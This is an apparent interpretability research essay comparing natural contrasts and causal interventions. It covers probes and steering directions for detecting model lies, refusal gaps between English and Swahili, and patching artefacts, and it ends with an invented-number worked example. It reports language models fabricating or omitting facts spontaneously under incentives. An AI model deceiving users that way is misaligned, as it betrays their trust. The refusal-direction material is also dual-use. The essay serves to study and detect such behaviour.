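Spontaneous lies aren't confounded with an explicit instruction, but they are scarce. Gemini's 9.38% comes from six conversations. When the customer-service study repeated its runs for three models, lying rates within a single domain changed between runs by an average of 9.0 percentage points under the incentive and 3.1 under the instruction. Judging by the percentages, Luikham's test of whether steering suppresses spontaneous fabrications seems to have used about 29 scenarios. Detectors that flag 2% of 122 lies have caught two or three of them.

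The labels for spontaneous lies are also less certain. Luikham labelled instructed lies using the instruction, but spontaneous lies need a judge. A person who rated 120 replies agreed with Luikham's judge on 85% of fabrications and 82% of omissions. The judge sometimes counted an omission when the reply left out only details the user didn't need.

Small changes to the judge's instructions can also change which replies are labelled deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues labelled the same 200 replies using two versions of a judge prompt, and the share labelled deceptive was 23.5% with one and 30.0% with the other. The labels differed on 27 replies, of which a person judged nine deceptive, 11 truthful and seven ambiguous. A contrast between deceptive and truthful replies built from such borderline cases could capture vagueness or tact instead of lying.

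The scenario is another confounder. If a model lies about a factory injury but reports a late delivery honestly, any difference between the two cases may come from the subject, the stakes or the threatened penalty rather than from the lying. Pairing honest and dishonest replies to the same scenario removes these differences, but it limits the results to borderline cases, as with refusals that flip.

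### One mechanism or two?

Instructed lies may come from a different mechanism than spontaneous ones. Alternatively, a single mechanism may produce both, with the instruction making it more active and adding signals of its own. A simple sum shows how a shared mechanism could give the results that Luikham found:

instructed difference = lying + instruction

spontaneous difference = lying + scenario

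Each term is a direction in activation space. If the three directions are at right angles to each other and equally long, the cosine similarity between the two differences is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. Luikham measured 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission; chance would give about 0.01. The sum also explains why transfer was asymmetric. A probe trained on instructed lies can detect the instruction, which is missing from spontaneous lies, while a probe trained on spontaneous lies has to use some other signal.

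Luikham offers other explanations for the asymmetry. Spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can easily detect instructed lies too. Their noisier labels may also have made the probe less likely to rely on features specific to one setting. The shared term could also be a trace of the false words themselves, which both kinds of lie contain, rather than a mechanism for lying.

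One row of Luikham's table counts against that last possibility. The probe that detected spontaneous lies with 89.3% accuracy was trained only on the last token of the instructed prompts, before the model had written any reply. It was trained to separate prompts that asked for honesty from prompts that asked for deception, yet it also detected spontaneous lies as the model wrote them. The model seems to represent something about deception both when it reads an instruction to deceive and when it lies without one. This could be just the concept of deception, which need not cause the model to lie.

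Steering gives causal evidence that supports the same conclusion. Adding the instructed direction in the spontaneous scenarios raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and 35% for random directions. But for omissions in spontaneous scenarios, the spontaneous direction worked slightly better. Luikham suggests that instructed directions have larger effects because instructed deception is "loud" inside the model. All the directions were applied at the same length, so if loudness matters, it is probably because it makes the direction cleaner. Studies of refusal found that several different directions can control one behaviour, so these effects don't prove that the two kinds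 of lie share a cause.

On balance, the evidence favours a partly shared mechanism for clear lies. For subtle ones it is undecided, since the near-chance scores that Hollinsworth and colleagues found could mean that the shared signal is weak in such lies or that it is absent. Three further tests would help to separate the readings:

| Test | If the mechanism is shared | If there are two mechanisms |
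|---|---|---|
| Compare instructed and spontaneous lies that are equally blatant | The gap in detection mostly closes | A gap remains |
| Ablate components found from spontaneous lies | Both kinds of lie become rarer | Mainly spontaneous lies become rarer |
| Ablate components found from instructed lies, leaving out those that respond to any instruction | Both kinds become rarer | Mainly instructed lies become rarer |

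Runs in which a model disobeys an instruction to lie would also be useful. Gemini told the truth in eight of the 64 instructed conversations described above. If a direction scores these honest replies as lies, it is tracking the instruction to lie.

The ablations need a control, because damaging a model's ability to write false sentences would reduce both kinds of lie. Researchers could check that the ablated model still writes fiction and plays characters with false beliefs. They could also limit the search to activations just before the first false word, comparing lying and honest samples from the same scenario, to avoid mistaking components that only help write the lie for its cause.

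## When does a natural contrast beat a designed intervention?

Most of the firm causal conclusions about refusal and lying come from interventions, such as removing a direction and watching the behaviour change. But an intervention can change behaviour by putting a model into a state it never reaches on its own. A natural contrast avoids this problem because all its activations come from ordinary runs, though it can't show which differences between those runs cause the difference in behaviour.

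### States the model never reaches

Suppose a model's natural activations, plotted in two dimensions, fill a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin. One run lies at the right edge, (1, 0), and another at the top, (0, 1). If a researcher copies the first coordinate of the right-edge run into the top run, the result is (1, 1), which is outside the circle even though both coordinates came from natural runs.

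In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use a circle like this to show that patching part of an activation can take a model outside its natural range. They also tested three common methods on real models: adding a difference in means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and patching along learned directions. All three shifted activations by more than the natural variation between samples.

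This is harmless if later layers ignore the unusual part of the activation, but misleading if it switches on components that ordinary runs don't use. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how that can happen. It reads four numbers, a, b, c and d, and passes them to three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than zero, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and a researcher adds this difference to both B states to try to turn them into A:

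| State | a, b, c, d | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

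The intervention works in both cases. In the first, it works only through unit 3, which is zero in every natural state. In the second, it works through unit 1, which the network also uses for one of the natural A states. Someone who looked only at the output would count both cases as evidence about how the network recognises A.

Such a change can also have delayed effects. In a version of the network with a third class, the active unit 3 makes the network output that class in some contexts where it never would in an ordinary run.

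Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. In this example, the network no longer classifies the result as A, which they take as confirmation that the original effect came from leaving the natural range. However, the result is the average of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and an average of natural states may itself be a state the model never reaches. The same concern applies to any direction computed as a difference in means.

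### A part with more effect than the whole

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a way for patching to succeed through an unused route. Their example network turns an input x into three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x, then computes

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3.

The output equals the input, and only h3 transmits the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

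An input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along a direction that combines h1 and h2 equally adds half of the difference in h1, which is 4, to each of the two units. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5, even though the patch didn't change h3, the only unit that normally carries the signal to the output.

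Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, on a task where the model completes a sentence with one of two names. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the output the researcher wants. Patching along the trained direction in one layer's feedforward network removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, but patching the network's whole activation strengthened that preference by 8%.

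Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They showed that the test for an illusion can reject a genuine direction. The test removes the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output of the next weights, then checks whether the effect remains. For h3 in the small network, this removes 80% of the effect. Wu and colleagues also pointed out that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they considered a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the answer, so one component can shift the model's preference a long way without reversing it.

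The disagreement is partly about whether "illusion" is the right word. Both sides accept that a trained part of an activation can have an effect that the whole activation does not. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures how often this happens and examines why. It compares each trained direction with a patch that copies the whole activation from another natural run. This patch is not trained, so its effect comes from the network alone.

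Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In one small Qwen model reading film reviews, a trained direction just before the output moved the answer 2.98 times as far as replacing the entire input did, so the rest of the activation must have moved it about 1.98 times as far the other way. The standard training goal keeps rewarding larger effects, and most of the excess disappeared when they trained directions to match the natural effect instead.

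This concern applies mainly to directions that researchers train for their effect. The vectors that Wollschläger and colleagues trained to control refusal may be inflated in this way, while a difference in means isn't trained at all. Matching the natural effect also doesn't prove that a direction is the right one. In the three-unit network, the misleading patch had exactly the same effect as copying the whole state.

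### Can researchers detect the wrong route?

Nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real model work through an unused route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted such routes in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could then switch the routes off to see which successful interventions had depended on them.

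Distance from natural activations was nearly useless as a warning sign of misleading success. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures identified the misleading successes with below-chance AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Interventions that used a planted route often produced activations closer to natural ones than genuine interventions did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change may be enough to trigger a planted route, while a genuine success often requires a larger change.

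A test of the later layers worked better. It restricts each later unit to its range in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted route pushed individual units outside their range. But when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Refinements helped only in some cases.

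With standard interventions on unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on later units being outside their natural range. The exception was distributed alignment search in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of its few successes on a grammar task showed this dependence after the researchers barred it from using the most obvious directions. The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring, because the same test detected at most 2.6% of the planted routes that kept every unit within its range.

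Trained directions are especially suspect. On the pronoun task, when distributed alignment search could use a planted route that pushed units out of range, it did so for 81 to 100% of its successes. A high success rate was therefore not evidence about the models' own mechanism.

### How large is the push?

Intervening on a direction that the model uses can still mislead if the change is far larger than any that occurs naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured this on simple word tasks in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They gave Llama ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a word to translate. They then shuffled the translations so that the examples no longer showed the task. Qwen had to convert verbs from the present to the past tense. They tried to restore the right answer in the shuffled runs by steering or by copying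 activations from the unshuffled runs.

Their reference was a patch that copied the correct run's final-token activation at the chosen layer and every later one. As a share of its effect, the other interventions achieved:

| Intervention | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct run's activation at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
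| Add the steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At its usual strength, the steering vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. In Qwen, three comparison directions of the same size worked at least as well. Steering clearly controlled the answer, but not by recreating the model's natural state at that point. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, and chose them because steering worked well there.

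The warning in the first row also applies to natural values. Copying a natural activation at a single layer and position may have no effect because the model also holds the relevant information elsewhere. A failed patch therefore doesn't rule out that the component contributes as part of a wider change.

Another experiment in the same study provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained a model to track a state as it read a series of moves, then changed one hidden part of that state in the activations while leaving the text alone. In two versions of the task, the model's next step followed from the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so later computation was using the edited value as a state rather than just being pushed towards one answer.

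There is also a mathematical reason why steering can't single out one direction. For small changes, a matrix J converts a change in the activations into a change in the output. If J sends some direction u to zero, then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv,

so steering along v and along v + u gives the same output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* uses this argument to prove that, within the approximation, infinitely many directions are equally good.

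Its experiments support only the weaker claim that adding random perpendicular directions hardly changed the scores classifiers gave the text for traits such as formality. In Qwen, the added direction moved the raw next-token scores by 40.9, nearly as much as the 43.7 from formality steering itself, so steering with and without it did not produce equivalent model outputs.

A natural contrast shows which of these directions change in ordinary runs and by how much, so a researcher doesn't have to choose among them. The researcher can also use the contrast to set the size of an intervention, and so test the change that actually occurred.

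### What a contrast can't show

The three-unit network shows the opposite weakness just as clearly. Someone who compares the natural runs for inputs 1 and 5 will find that h1 and h3 differ by the same amount, with nothing to indicate that h1 has no effect. Someone who only intervenes will find that h2 has the strongest effect of all, with nothing to indicate that the network never uses it. Only the two methods together identify h3:

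| Unit | Differs between natural runs | Affects the output when changed |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | Yes | No |
| h2 | No | Yes |
| h3 | Yes | Yes |

Bundled differences like those in h1 and h3 are the main problem with contrasts between languages and formats. A contrast also cannot reveal a mechanism that never varies. If a model needs some component for every refusal, and that component works equally well in English and Swahili, comparing the two languages won't find it. Wang and colleagues had to remove the English refusal direction to find the mechanism that many languages share.

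A natural contrast also cannot test sufficiency, meaning whether restoring one difference would be enough to restore the behaviour. Aziz and colleagues had to raise the harmfulness scores to learn that this was often enough in Gemma but not in Qwen.

### Changing the prompt instead

Editing the prompt is a third option. It is a deliberate change, like an intervention on activations, but the model then runs normally and reaches whatever state the new prompt produces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this method to explain thousands of unexpected behaviours, mostly in response to real users' prompts. Their system, CHIVE, comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme and works in four steps:

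1. It samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts.
2. An investigating model reads the responses and picks out an unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, sampling new responses each time to measure how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate judge rates how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a short function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It gave a wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b". The original names had apparently led the model to treat the inputs as the limits of a range.

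Karvonen and colleagues then used these experiments to test interpretability tools. A predicting model read a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations. Two of the tools describe activations or answer questions about them in plain language, and the third is a sparse autoencoder.

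Across two target models and predictors from three companies, no predictor with tools did better than one given only the transcript. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The output of one plain-language tool included such a link for 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

This result is evidence against inferring causes by reading activations, which is all a natural contrast does until someone intervenes, but it doesn't count against interventions because the tools could only read. The researchers excluded steering and patching because a predictor that could intervene might simply approximate the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The tools also described single transcripts, whereas a contrast compares runs with different outcomes, so the result doesn't rule out using contrasts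 to find candidates.

In an accompanying post, Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations. They still conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until someone tests them with an experiment.

Prompt edits show which words matter but not which components respond to them, and a single edit may change several things at once. CHIVE's main evaluation leaves out behaviours that shift with trivial changes of wording, which may include many of the borderline refusals that make natural contrasts possible.

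### Checking one method against the other

Economists have argued for decades about how far to trust evidence that doesn't come from controlled experiments. Robert LaLonde studied this question in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), using an American job programme of the 1970s that had admitted applicants at random. Because admission was random, comparing those admitted with those turned away gave a trustworthy estimate of the programme's effect. It raised men's yearly earnings by nearly $900.

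LaLonde then replaced the applicants who had been turned away with people from national surveys, as a researcher without a trial would have to do. He applied the standard statistical adjustments of the time. Many of the resulting estimates were far from the experimental one, and some showed a large loss instead of a gain. The usual checks on the adjustments did not reliably show which estimates to trust.

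In *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* (2010), Angus Deaton raised a different objection to natural experiments, that the people an instrument happens to influence may not be the ones the researcher wanted to study. He thought economists were choosing their questions to suit the available instruments. He did not regard controlled trials as a full solution, because a trial's average effect doesn't explain why a programme works and so may not carry over to another setting.

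In his reply, *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2010), Guido Imbens accepted that the local average treatment effect (LATE) is often not the effect researchers most want. But he preferred a credible answer for some people to an answer for everyone that rests on doubtful assumptions. Researchers can report the local effect and then argue separately about how far it extends.

Both sides of the dispute between Deaton and Imbens apply to prompts that flip between refusal and compliance. Deaton would object that we may learn little about other prompts from studying these, and Imbens would reply that the findings are still sound for the prompts studied. A model researcher can go further than Imbens could by intervening on the other prompts too.

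LaLonde needed a rare case in which a trial and survey data covered the same programme. With an open model, researchers can make the same kind of comparison whenever they like. They can use a natural contrast to predict how much a component contributes to a failure, then change the component to test the prediction. Recording the results over many failures would show them which kinds of contrast tend to identify the right component.

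The analogy is imperfect because LaLonde could treat the trial as the correct answer, whereas an intervention on a model can itself be wrong, as the planted routes showed. An intervention is therefore a fair check only if it stays close to what happens in ordinary runs.

### Which method suits which question?

| Situation | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Several directions can control refusal, and the question is which one failed | Natural contrast, followed by a patch | Only the contrast shows which direction changed |
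| A steering vector works, but only at great strength | Natural contrast | It gives the size of the ordinary change |
| A model lies without an instruction to do so | Natural contrast, followed by ablation | Instructed lies also contain a response to the instruction |
| Many activations change together, as in translation | Intervention | It can restore one difference at a time |
| A component has the same value in every run | Intervention | There is nothing to compare |
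| The model always refuses the prompt | Intervention | There are no complying runs |
| A developer wants to change the behaviour, whatever causes it | Intervention | Control is the goal, so the original cause matters less |
| Certain words in the prompt may be responsible | Prompt edits | The model stays in states it reaches by itself |
| The model's weights are not public | Prompt edits and repeated sampling | Nobody outside the company can set the activations |

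A natural contrast is better than a designed intervention for finding out what went wrong in a particular set of failures. Even then, it gives only a candidate explanation, which still needs to be tested.

### A combined procedure

The following example, with invented numbers, applies both methods to the refusal gap between English and Swahili.

1. **Find the contrast.** The researcher collects 400 harmful requests and 400 harmless ones in both languages. She keeps every request, including those the model treats the same way in both, to avoid selecting on the outcome. She reads the activations just before the reply. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found that vectors from the end of a prompt steered successfully 48% of the time on average, compared with 20% for vectors averaged over finished answers.

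2. **State the assumptions.** She assumes that the translations are as harmful as the originals and that the judge is equally accurate in both languages. She has native speakers check a sample of each. She does not assume that language affects refusal only through the component she will choose, because the patch will test that.

3. **Pick a candidate on half the data.** She splits the requests at random, keeping both versions of each request in the same half. In the first half, she looks for a harmfulness direction whose score falls in Swahili. Searching many layers will always turn up something that looks promising, so the second half has to stay unseen. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of locating mechanisms, likewise separate the data for finding a mechanism from the data for testing it, and keep one test set private.

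4. **Make a prediction.** In the first half, each extra unit of the score raises refusal by 10 points, and harmful requests score 2.4 units lower in Swahili. Restoring the score should therefore raise refusal by about 24 points. She writes this down before she looks at the second half.

5. **Add a control outcome.** This is a result that should not change if the explanation is right but would change under a rival one. In the draft lottery, earnings before the lottery served this purpose, since later military service could not have affected them. Here she uses refusal of harmless Swahili requests. If the patch raises that too, it may simply be making the model refuse everything.

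6. **Patch in values from natural runs.** For each Swahili request in the second half, she sets the score to the value it had in the English original. As Mueller and colleagues note, values from other real inputs are ones that a component would actually take. Their combination with the rest of the Swahili run may still be unusual, so she also checks whether later units leave their normal range. For comparison, she makes a random change of the same size and copies the whole English activation at the same position.

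7. **Report the share of the gap.** The model refuses 90% of the harmful requests in English, so the gap is 40 points.

| Change to the Swahili runs | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% | 0% |
| Random change of the same size | 51% | 6% | 2.5% |
| Score set to its English value | 72% | 7% | 55% |
| Whole English activation copied | 80% | 7% | 75% |

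The rise of 22 points is close to the predicted 24, and the control outcome barely moved, but the result is less precise than it looks. If 48 of the 200 harmful requests changed from an answer to a refusal and four changed the other way, the standard error of the rise is about 3.3 points. If we also treat the gap as exact, the share of the gap is between roughly 39% and 71%.

The score closed less of the gap than the whole activation did. If it had closed more, Tanyel and Ayvaz's result would suggest that the rest of the activation was counteracting the score, and the excess should not count as part of the model's own mechanism. Copying the whole activation left a quarter of the gap, so some of the cause must lie at other positions or in how the model writes its reply.

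If the score had closed only 5% of the gap, she would have to reject it as the main explanation at that position, no matter how well it separated refusals from answers. She could then test other positions, or several together, but she would need new requests to confirm any finding.
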